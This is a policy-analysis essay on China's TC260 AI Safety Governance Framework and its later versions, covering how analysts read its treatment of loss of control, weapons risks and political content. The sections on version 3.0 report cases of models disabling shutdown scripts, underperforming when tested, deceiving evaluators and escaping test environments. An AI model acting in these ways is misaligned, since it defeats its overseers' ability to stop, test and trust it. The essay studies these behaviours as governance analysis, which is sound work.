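# How outside analysts read China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0

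## What the framework is and what it says about extreme risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is a Chinese guide to the risks of artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) is part of China's national standards body and drafts many of the country's technical standards for AI. The guide covers 26 risks. Most are familiar from AI policy, such as biased outputs, leaked personal data, faked images, and answers that sound right but are wrong. Two could do far more harm. AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, which is known as loss of control. The 2024 text is version 1.0 (Framework 1.0), and a revised version 2.0 followed in September 2025.

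### Who issued it, and with what force

The committee released the document on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, holds the event every year. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the CAC guided the project. They also place TC260 under the CAC, although the committee formally belongs to the Standardization Administration. Gao Lin, who directs the CAC's Cyber Security Coordination Bureau, called the framework one of the year's "landmark achievements" in AI governance, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

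Framework 1.0 has no legal force. In *China: Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, an account for practising lawyers, Zhang describes it as not a law, a regulation or even a national standard, and treats its guidelines as recommendations. By contrast, the same committee, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024, which supports a binding regulation on generative AI. Companies that file their services with the authorities should run the safety assessments it sets out and submit the reports. It also sets numerical limits. For example, a developer may not collect training data from a source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". Framework 1.0 has no such limits, and no deadlines or penalties.

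TC260 states in the opening paragraph that the framework's purpose is to implement the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short statement of principles from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023. The Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), which follows Chinese standards for a European audience, reported that within weeks of the introduction Gao was proposing that Chinese standards bodies use the Initiative as a guiding framework. Framework 1.0 reuses a good deal of the Initiative's wording. Both texts include tiered management of AI and a testing system based on risk levels. Both also contain a complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the global AI supply chain. This is a diplomatic grievance in the Initiative, but Framework 1.0 lists it as one of its 26 safety risks, with export restrictions as an example.

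### Safety, security and *anquan*

The framework's supply-chain grievance seems less out of place in a document about AI safety when read in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". Two weeks before the framework came out, Sheehan (2024) warned in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the word often blurs the distinction between the extreme risks that "AI safety" calls to mind in international debate and a much wider field that includes the cybersecurity of AI models and the control of politically sensitive content.

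Whether a translator chooses "safety" or "security" can change which risks seem important to an English reader. One of the 26 entries is headed "Risks of information and content safety", which might lead a reader to expect a passage about scams or self-harm. The description mentions false information and privacy, but it also lists threats to "national security, ideological security". If the heading said "content security", the entry would read as a matter of political control, which it partly is. Loss of control, by contrast, looks like a central concern in a document on AI "safety", but in one on AI "security" it looks like an unusual item in a long list about hacking, data leaks and chips.

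The same Chinese word has been translated as both "safety" and "security". TC260 used "safety" in the framework's official English title. Xinhua, reporting the release, called it a "security governance framework", and Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, a report for the state-run newspaper China Daily, also used "security". Seven months earlier, TC260 had chosen "security" for the English title of its February requirements. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated those requirements, it used "safety" instead. Its translator explained in a note that the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. Because TC260 translated the word in two ways within one year, it would be rash to read much into "safety" in the September title, which may have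 been a signal to foreign readers or a translator's habit.

The meaning of *anquan* is easier to establish in a standard that companies must work with. TC260's February requirements later became a national standard, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined its list of 31 main risks. Some match international practice, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

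TC260 issued its own English version of Framework 1.0 alongside the original, so readers without Chinese do not depend on outside translators. SESEC links to a full copy, with a disclaimer that the English is TC260's. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, carries TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as plain text, but dates it 1 September and includes a warning that tables may be missing. A missing table would matter because the one at the end of the framework shows which remedy TC260 has in mind for each risk.

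### Twenty-six risks and their remedies

TC260 divides the risks into two classes of thirteen. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and application risks from its use.

| Class | Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Unexplainable decisions, bias, invented facts |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Unlawful collection, poisoned training data |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors, disrupted chip supply |
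| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Harmful content, automated cyberattacks |
| Application | Real-world | 3 | Failures in self-driving cars, crime, weapons |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination, upheaval in the social order, loss of control |

After the risks, the framework lists 21 technical measures, then ten broader governance measures such as labelling AI output and training specialists, and finally guidelines for four groups: developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. In the closing table, TC260 matches each of the 26 risks to the technical measures meant to address it, but matches governance measures only to whole groups of risks.

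The framework sorts risks by where they come from. It does not rank them by severity, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). The same list includes help with a biological weapon and news feeds that show people only what they already like. Readers can judge how seriously TC260 took the extreme risks only by looking at what it proposed to do about them.

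### Loss of control

The last of the 26 entries covers loss of control in one sentence. Under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", TC260 warns that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

TC260 had already raised the subject in its February requirements, which told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. When TC260 began turning those requirements into a national standard, the first draft, from May 2024, left out such long-term risks, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The subject returned in September in the framework, which is not binding.

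TC260 does not define loss of control, and no settled definition existed for it to use. More than a year later, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), still found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. The glossary distinguishes between a system failing to run as people intended and people losing the ability to manage it. Both senses appear in Framework 1.0. In the entry on economic and social risks, "loss of control" is a malfunction that misuse or an outside attack might cause in a self-driving car or a power network. Only the final entry concerns AI that takes control for itself.

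In the framework's closing table, TC260 lists one technical measure for this risk, number 4.2.4(b). Under this measure, AI systems should have efficient "emergency management and control measures" if they are used in key sectors, such as government departments, critical information infrastructure and services that affect public health and safety.

Measure 4.2.4(b) covers AI already in use, for example in a ministry or a hospital. An emergency control can help when such a system misbehaves, but not when a very capable model still in training copies itself to servers outside the company developing it. The measure does not call for tests of whether a model can replicate itself or for limits on how far it may act alone. TC260 also assigns this measure to the risk that AI will unsettle the traditional social order, including people's views on "employment, fertility, and education", so it is unlikely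 to have been designed with self-replicating software in mind.

The governance column adds little, because all thirteen application risks share the same five measures: tiered management, traceability, training of specialists, public education together with industry self-regulation, and international cooperation. Research into explaining AI decisions and a national mechanism for responding to AI emergencies look more relevant to a system that slips out of control, but TC260 lists both as measures for inherent risks instead.

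Framework 1.0 also changes who has to keep AI under control. The 2023 Initiative gives that duty to research and development organisations, which are to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The nearest equivalent in Framework 1.0 is in the guidelines for users in key sectors, who should make sure that AI products "remain subject to human control" and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The ten guidelines for developers contain no such line, and the closest they come is a request for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning methods that make a system's behaviour fit human values, so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. TC260 classes loss of control as an ethical risk, so a generous reader could count this as a second remedy, though TC260 does not make the connection.

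### Weapons and cyberattacks

The weapons entry is more concrete. TC260 describes AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles. It adds cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. The table lists two technical measures for this risk. Providers should limit a service to what its users need and cut features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing what their systems are ultimately used for, and TC260 specifically names preventing the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction as the aim.

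A third measure applies before a model exists. Developers should select training data strictly to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Oddly, TC260 lists this measure against improper or poisoned training data and data leakage, not against the weapons risk. Someone who read only the weapons row of the table would miss the one measure meant to keep this knowledge out of the model.

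The table contains other strange pairings of risks and measures. The only technical measure it lists against accidents in finance, energy or self-driving is tracing end use to prevent weapons manufacture. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, TC260 lists only a mechanism to protect the model from tampering, which would not help the victim of an attack carried out with an intact model. TC260 matched measures to risks only roughly, which may partly explain the thin entry for loss of control.

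But rough drafting explains only part of the difference between the framework's treatment of weapons and of loss of control. For weapons, specific measures exist, though one is in the wrong row. For loss of control, there are no misplaced measures to find beyond the line about alignment algorithms. TC260 had worked out roughly how an AI company might hinder a weapons programme, but it had done little more than name the problem of AI that resists its operators.

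### A register for the most capable systems

Another proposal could eventually affect both risks. In section 5.1, TC260 recommends that China "register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in certain industries, and require them to have safety protections throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. This is the only place in Framework 1.0 where a system's capability would trigger an obligation regardless of its use. TC260 does not give a figure for the threshold or name the authority that would keep the register.

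Early readers disagreed about how large a step the registration proposal was. MLex read it as a record-filing requirement, like those that developers of large models in China already faced. DLA Piper read it as requiring official assessment and approval before a product reaches the market, which is stronger than the word "register" in TC260's English version. The firm still thought the proposal might loosen the rules, because it understood existing rules to require approval for every AI system. Zhang thought the existing requirement probably covered only systems able to influence public opinion, in which case the proposal would extend registration to new areas such as finance, education and healthcare.

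## How outside analysts read the first version

Analysts outside the Chinese government have read Framework 1.0 in two main ways. Some see the entries on weapons and loss of control as part of growing official worry about extreme AI risks. Others see a political document that is mainly about the Communist Party's control of information and China's influence over global rules. Most also draw on speeches, company pledges and binding rules, and the best-known argument that official concern is growing was published before the framework.

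### The case for growing concern

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published his article on 27 August 2024. It does not discuss the framework, which TC260 released 13 days later. He wrote that for most of the previous five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared Western fears of an AI catastrophe, but that he now saw "mounting evidence" that they did.

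Sheehan first cites Chinese scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. Gao and his co-authors argued that the result would be catastrophic without enough countermeasures. Western researchers had given similar warnings before, but Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that raised the possibility of human extinction. They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Sheehan thought such scientists had more influence in China than in the United States, because Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies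 and business leaders keep a lower profile.

Official language changed more slowly. In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued six ethical norms for AI, one of which included keeping AI under human control at all times. Sheehan called this only a first hint, because it was soft law from a single ministry. Xi Jinping's *Global AI Governance Initiative* repeated the idea two years later. In July 2024, the Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, and called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

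Sheehan inferred what "safety" meant there partly from where the phrase appeared. The leaders had put it in a passage on public security and disaster prevention, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and had covered AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that they meant large-scale threats to the public, not censorship.

Sheehan was less sure which threats were meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", but not AI that escapes control. An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came closer by calling for research into keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Sheehan also doubted how much to read into China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI from the British government's 2023 summit, because the declaration placed no new requirements on signatories and signing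 it kept China in the international discussions. He wrote that China's leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States as about AI's risks.

He named two signs to watch for. The first was regulators requiring developers to test their models for particular risks. The second, which he thought stronger, was a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in 2023 to test advanced models. Framework 1.0 provided neither. TC260 asked developers to run regular safety tests, with simulations in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), but named no dangerous ability to test for. The second sign came in February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts it as a safety institute, though one that faces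 obstacles to gaining influence.

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville (2024) interviewed Sheehan for China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. The interview was published on 19 September, ten days after the framework, but Sheehan does not mention the framework there either. The conversation may predate the framework's release, since an editor's note shows that it took place before 14 September, when the CAC published its draft rules on labelling AI content.

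In the interview, Sheehan said that when Party leaders used to speak of AI safety, they mostly meant ideological security, political stability and control of content. Over the previous year they had begun to use the term in a more Western sense, and some documents grouped AI with large industrial accidents. He also thought AI policy had moved up the hierarchy, from a matter of managing public opinion, which leaders could leave to the CAC, to a matter of national power. When Colville asked how well those leaders understood the technology, he answered, "we don't really know". He could only infer their views from the people they associated with, such as Yao, to whom Xi had sent a letter of congratulation.

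Framework 1.0 fits this account fairly well. Before ChatGPT, Sheehan said, only the science ministry had referred to loss of control, while the CAC wrote rules about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. By September 2024, a committee working under the CAC's guidance was warning of AI that copies itself and seeks power. Concern about loss of control had reached the agency that regulates chatbots, though this doesn't show what the agency planned to do about it.

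### Named risks, few matching measures

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that writes for an international audience, gave the framework a mixed review in its newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #17*. Its work with state-backed Chinese laboratories might have inclined it to be generous. It found "substantial treatment" of frontier risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of control and help with weapons or major cyberattacks. But it also found that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks".

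The framework's closing table supports this criticism for loss of control and cyberattacks, where the listed measures don't address the danger. The criticism is too harsh in the case of weapons, since TC260 did propose keeping weapons material out of training data and tracing what customers use AI for. Both measures lack detail, but so do nearly all the others.

Concordia AI tempered its criticism by pointing to three broader governance measures: research on explainability, tracking and sharing information about safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards. The explainability proposal is the most relevant to loss of control, because TC260 wants the research to cover error correction and to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems". However, TC260 matched only international cooperation with the frontier risks.

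*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (October 2024) identifies Chinese institutions that the British and American safety institutes could usefully talk to. It lists TC260 among the five most promising, but only for standards. It cites the framework as a main piece of evidence for this choice, because the framework covers weapons and loss of control as well as bias and misinformation. It also notes that the framework, like the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, gives no specific guidance on how to carry out its recommendations.

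Their advice is awkward to follow because the CAC guided the framework, and they considered the CAC an "undesirable counterpart" because of its central role in censorship. A foreign institute would have to deal with the committee while keeping its distance from the regulator behind it. The researchers suggested approaching individuals who had worked directly on AI safety standards. That might help, but those individuals would still be drafting for the CAC.

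### The case that political control comes first

Colville expressed doubts about the framework in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), which he wrote two days after the release. He called the passage about AI seizing control a "final flourish" on a long list of risks that many experts around the world would recognise. He thought the document was "more a roadmap — or even a wishlist". He pointed out that companies were not consistently following China's 2022 rules requiring watermarks on AI-generated video. Some large video services removed the watermark as a perk for paying subscribers.

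The point about enforcement is stronger than the one about the flourish. TC260 did not rank its risks, so being last on the list may not be significant. Sheehan's inference from where a phrase appears in the Third Plenum decision is safer, because the leaders grouped AI with other, similar dangers in that document.

By July 2025, Colville was arguing against the broader belief that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging. He named Sheehan, Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as people who had encouraged it. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville's article for China Media Project is based on the national standard that grew out of TC260's February 2024 requirements, and does not discuss Framework 1.0. The standard's list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values".

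Under this standard, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. Colville looked at sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped to write. Some test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones. One question to three chatbots is a small sample, but the answers are what one would expect if companies had trained their models to pass tests like these.

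Colville disagrees with Singer (2025) about a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer saw "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in China and the United States on the need for safeguards. The pledge resembled the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies had signed in Seoul that May, sometimes word for word, and the signatories of both promised red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Colville replied that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the national standard, where red-teaming includes the political question bank. In his view, the Chinese companies meant something different by the promise than their Western counterparts did.

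Singer had claimed less than this reply suggests. He described a "strong similarity" between the two sets of commitments, but conceded that they differed on an important point. The Seoul signatories concentrated on red lines, thresholds of danger that a model must not cross, while the Chinese pledge gave more room to data and infrastructure security. He also had an explanation for Chinese documents that look home-grown. He argued that Chinese leaders often launch a domestic project in "Party-speak" shortly before joining an international effort, because an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. Xi introduced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* about two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. If Singer is right, we can learn little from the framework's opening tribute to that Initiative about whether its drafters care about frontier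 risks.

Colville's evidence does not directly contradict Sheehan either. Sheehan had said that content control was the older and more common meaning of "safety", and that a second meaning was emerging beside it. One would expect the older meaning in a standard written to support a regulation on public chatbots. A bigger problem for Sheehan's view is that the first draft of this standard, which companies would have to work with in practice, kept core socialist values but left out TC260's earlier warnings about long-term risks, including weapons.

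Colville made one further argument, which would hold even if the two sides came to agree about loss of control. Some Western writers on AI safety count among the catastrophic risks the possibility that AI will help authoritarian governments control what people know and think. On that view, the Chinese standard adds to a catastrophic risk.

### The bid for influence abroad

Other readers paid more attention to the framework's international side. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, headlined its post on the day of release "China Unveils AI Safety Governance Framework to Lead Global Standards". Oxford Analytica, in *China seeks to shape global AI safety*, also read the framework as a sign of Beijing's ambition to shape global governance of AI safety. SESEC did not share their suspicion and described the framework as a neutral and adaptable "toolbox", well suited to adoption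 in other countries.

A year later, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described version 1.0 as a "declaration" of goals and principles, and version 2.0 as the manual. It also called 1.0 a "toolbox", but argued that its main value was in preparing for more detailed rules. It attributed a domestic motive to the CAC as well, which had been in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI and could keep its influence in the meantime by updating the framework each year.

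Geopolitechs mistakenly says that version 1.0 covers three types of risk: inherent risks, application risks and "derivative" risks, such as job losses, data centres' electricity use, students' loss of creativity and AI that becomes self-aware. TC260's 2024 text has only the first two types. It lists self-aware AI as an application risk and has a line about changing views on employment, but it does not mention data centres' electricity use or students' creativity. Geopolitechs lists the same three types for version 2.0 and seems to have attributed them to the earlier text by mistake.

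Geopolitechs' retrospective also understates the first version's international ambitions. It presents the call to develop global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS as an advance in version 2.0, but section 5.10 of version 1.0 already includes all four. In that section, TC260 also supports a new international institution for AI governance within the UN framework. It proposes closer cooperation with developing countries and with partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and suggests studying an "AI safety governance alliance" to give developing countries a greater voice. The evidence for a bid for influence is therefore stronger than the retrospective suggests.

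This may not count much against the growing-concern reading, because a government that feared losing control of AI would also have reason to want international rules. It is harder to tell whether loss of control appears in the framework mainly because foreigners expected to see it there. Sheehan had already raised the same doubt about Bletchley.

### Where the readings part

Outside analysts disagree about what *anquan* covers, whether the measures match the stated risks, whom the document addresses, and whether binding rules follow.

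Analysts all accept that *anquan* can cover both political control and catastrophe, but they differ over how much of its meaning concerns catastrophe. In his interview with Colville, Sheehan said that policy documents were now using "AI safety" to refer "quite specifically" to AI escaping human control and other very large-scale risks, which would exclude deepfakes. TC260 kept the older meaning alongside this newer one in Framework 1.0. It used the same Chinese words for "AI safety" in the title, but the risks it covered included realistic fake videos that fool face recognition, leaked business secrets and threats to "ideological security".

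The thin measures against frontier risks could mean that officials were only starting to think about the problem, or that they had little intention of acting on it. Lack of know-how explains some of the gap, particularly on loss of control, where TC260 had less existing work to draw on. FlagEval, the testing platform of the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, did not check whether a model could cause harm autonomously. But TC260 could have recommended testing whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, because Shanghai AI Lab, another government-backed institution, had already published tests that covered this, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

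Comparing the English and Chinese texts helps show whom the framework was written for. TC260's English text has "a risk of AI autonomously acquiring external resources" and trying to "seize control from humans". In China Media Project's translation from the Chinese, such behaviour "is not ruled out", and the AI might "compete with humans for control". The official English is slightly more alarming, which may be a translator's choice. It matters more that the warning appears in the Chinese text at all, since a gesture aimed only at foreigners would not have needed it there. The guidelines on passwords and data backups also show that TC260 was writing for Chinese companies and ministries too.

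In 2024, analysts could only predict whether binding rules would follow. SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the framework's basic elements within months, and thought future AI legislation would refer to it. Sheehan was doubtful about legislation and thought a national AI law was probably at least two years away. He described existing rules as "classic Chinese regulation", in which officials write down a great deal and enforce it selectively.

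China already had heavy, binding controls on public AI services. Developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). They must give regulators access to a model before release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. But the tests concern content, discrimination and other domestic priorities. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) agree that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, though they think regulators could extend the same system to more severe risks. TC260 took a small step in that direction in January 2025 by publishing a draft list of standards it might develop, including some on loss of control and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

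## What the 2025 and 2026 versions show about those readings

TC260 revised the framework in September 2025 and again in September 2026. Each version gave more attention to loss of control than the one before, and the 2026 version cited reports of AI models that had deceived their testers. This is evidence against the view that the 2024 passage about AI seizing control was only rhetoric. But the standards and rules that followed mostly deal with other matters, such as labels on AI content, politically sensitive answers and the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The later record supports Colville's doubts about whether action would follow better than it supports his doubts about the passage.

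### Weapons, open models and circuit breakers

Sheehan and Singer examined Framework 2.0 for Carnegie in October 2025, a month after its release. One large change concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Chinese developers had been releasing many of them, with general support from the government. Sheehan and Singer called the new text the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. TC260 warned that flaws in such a model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found "unsatisfying".

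In 2024, TC260 wrote that AI would reduce the skill needed to make weapons. It later went further, writing of a loss of control over the knowledge of how to make them. It mentioned that terrorists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

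Sheehan and Singer also report that version 2.0 addresses the weapons risk by keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. Framework 1.0 already included this measure, though their account of what changed could make it look new. TC260 had listed it against data risks instead of the weapons risk, so if Sheehan and Singer are right about the new pairing, TC260 mainly corrected its own table. Filtering the training data also would not stop a model from looking up a dangerous document after training, which was the danger TC260 had just added.

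The treatment of loss of control changed more. In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 put human control first and asked for a control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", it suggested "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut off a system that behaves dangerously. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote one of the Chinese expert commentaries on version 2.0, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

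TC260 also expanded the rest of the list, writing more about falling demand for labour, students' loss of independent thinking and emotional dependence on chatbots. Sheehan and Singer expected control of political content to remain the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Their article therefore supports the reading that concern about frontier risks is growing, and is also consistent with the view that these risks are only one part of a broad agenda.

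### From a future risk to reported cases

In 2024, TC260 put AI escaping human control last among the ethical risks, under a heading that placed it "in the future". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still lists this risk among the "derivative" risks, the class added in version 2.0, but also lists it among the risks of models themselves, alongside invented facts and weak safety training. According to this second entry, a model trying to complete a task may break rules, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

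TC260 supports the entry with a box of cases that it attributes to industry reports, whereas the 2024 version offered no cases. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep running after users told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and entered real outside systems. The box doesn't name the models or their developers, so a Chinese reader can't tell whether any of them were Chinese.

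The section on cyberattacks has changed in a similar way. The 2024 text was about people using AI to attack. TC260 now adds agents that, while pursuing a legitimate task, decide on their own to attack and carry out the attack. It says advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks on their own and broken through the limits of test environments.

TC260 goes further in the preface, writing that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites this warning and recent cases of agents escaping their test environments. She wants the United States and China to slow their race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to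 share safety information.

The last of version 3.0's five governing principles, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", appears new but probably predates that version. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) credits the 2025 version with governance principles against AI that might "break loose". In the 2026 wording, TC260 applies the principle to agents whose behaviour gets out of control. TC260 also calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks in its introduction to the principles.

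Two months earlier, in July 2026, Xi Jinping had also referred to "loss of control" in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of the risk specifically in relation to AI, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference. She doubted that it showed concern about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people intend. "Control" in Chinese AI policy has also meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to her to favour a broad meaning that included preserving human judgement and power.

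The word "control" has some of the ambiguity of *anquan*, but TC260's cases, such as a model disabling its own shutdown script or hiding its abilities from testers, are much less ambiguous than Xi's speech. AI safety researchers abroad commonly worry about such behavior, and it has little to do with censorship. On this point, Sheehan's claim that a second meaning of "safety" was emerging in China looks right, at least for the experts who draft these texts.

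Concordia AI also found that officials were paying attention to these risks outside the framework. On 10 September 2026, four days before the release, it headlined its brief no. 28 "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" ("AIxBio" means AI combined with biology). The lead item of no. 29, on 23 September, covered what version 3.0 revealed before a meeting between Xi and Donald Trump.

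Chinese institutions don't all treat the risk of AI escaping control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a safety report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might do so. The think tank rated this risk a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought it unlikely in the near term.

### Whether the remedies caught up

In 2024, TC260 matched only one technical measure to loss of control: emergency controls for AI in key sectors. The circuit breakers in the 2025 version fit the danger better because they are meant for stopping a system. But a circuit breaker only helps if the system can't disable it, and the cases in version 3.0 include models that disabled their shutdown scripts. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour raises new problems for interrupting a system and for trusting safety test results.

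Version 3.0 shifts emphasis towards agents, with an appendix on managing their risks that is longer than the chapter on technical countermeasures. However, the agent risks that TC260 lists in the main text are mostly practical security problems, such as stolen credentials, misread instructions, tampered tools and corrupted memory. Better security against these would also make it harder for an agent to exceed its permissions, but it would do less about a model that behaves well only while being tested.

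TC260 also wants the strength of safeguards to depend on the level of risk. Under the grading system introduced in version 2.0 and kept in 3.0, an AI system's grade depends on how capable it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. This only partly answers DLA Piper's observation that version 1.0 did not rank risks by severity, because TC260 grades individual systems and uses without saying whether, for example, bioweapons matter more than biased hiring. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

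Grading and safeguards both depend on good tests, and Chinese officials themselves see gaps in the country's testing. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the new version, quotes Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped write that version. Wang said China urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Testers have worked on these problems for years, so if routine testing for them is still incomplete, routine testing for deception is unlikely to be far along.

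In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its published results in 2025 had covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would follow. This testing comes close to one of the signs that Sheehan told readers in 2024 to watch for, but he meant tests that regulators require.

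### Who the framework is for

Sheehan and Singer considered whether TC260 was writing for a foreign or a domestic audience. If the framework was mainly diplomacy, it would be weaker evidence of what Chinese experts believe and which rules were coming. They found some evidence for a foreign audience. TC260 issued official English translations of both early versions, presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, and called for countries to share information about AI threats.

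Sheehan and Singer still concluded that the audience was mainly domestic. TC260 had released version 2.0 at China Cybersecurity Week, "a thoroughly domestic event", although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. China took a different proposal to the UN, on cooperation in spreading AI through the economy. The framework's acknowledgements list Chinese laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. They also argued that the framework had led to Chinese standards, but this argument is weaker than it appears.

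The third version fits their conclusion in most respects. TC260 again released it at Cybersecurity Week, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's support centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the bodies that worked on it. State media presented it to Chinese companies as practical advice. In the CNR report, an industry association's representative talked about collecting case studies for organisations that use AI and sending those organisations incident reports.

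But TC260 also made the international purpose more explicit. It again attached a full English version, and in its principle on cooperation it named the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for reaching a global framework. China had launched the organization in Shanghai two months earlier, with 29 founding members, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

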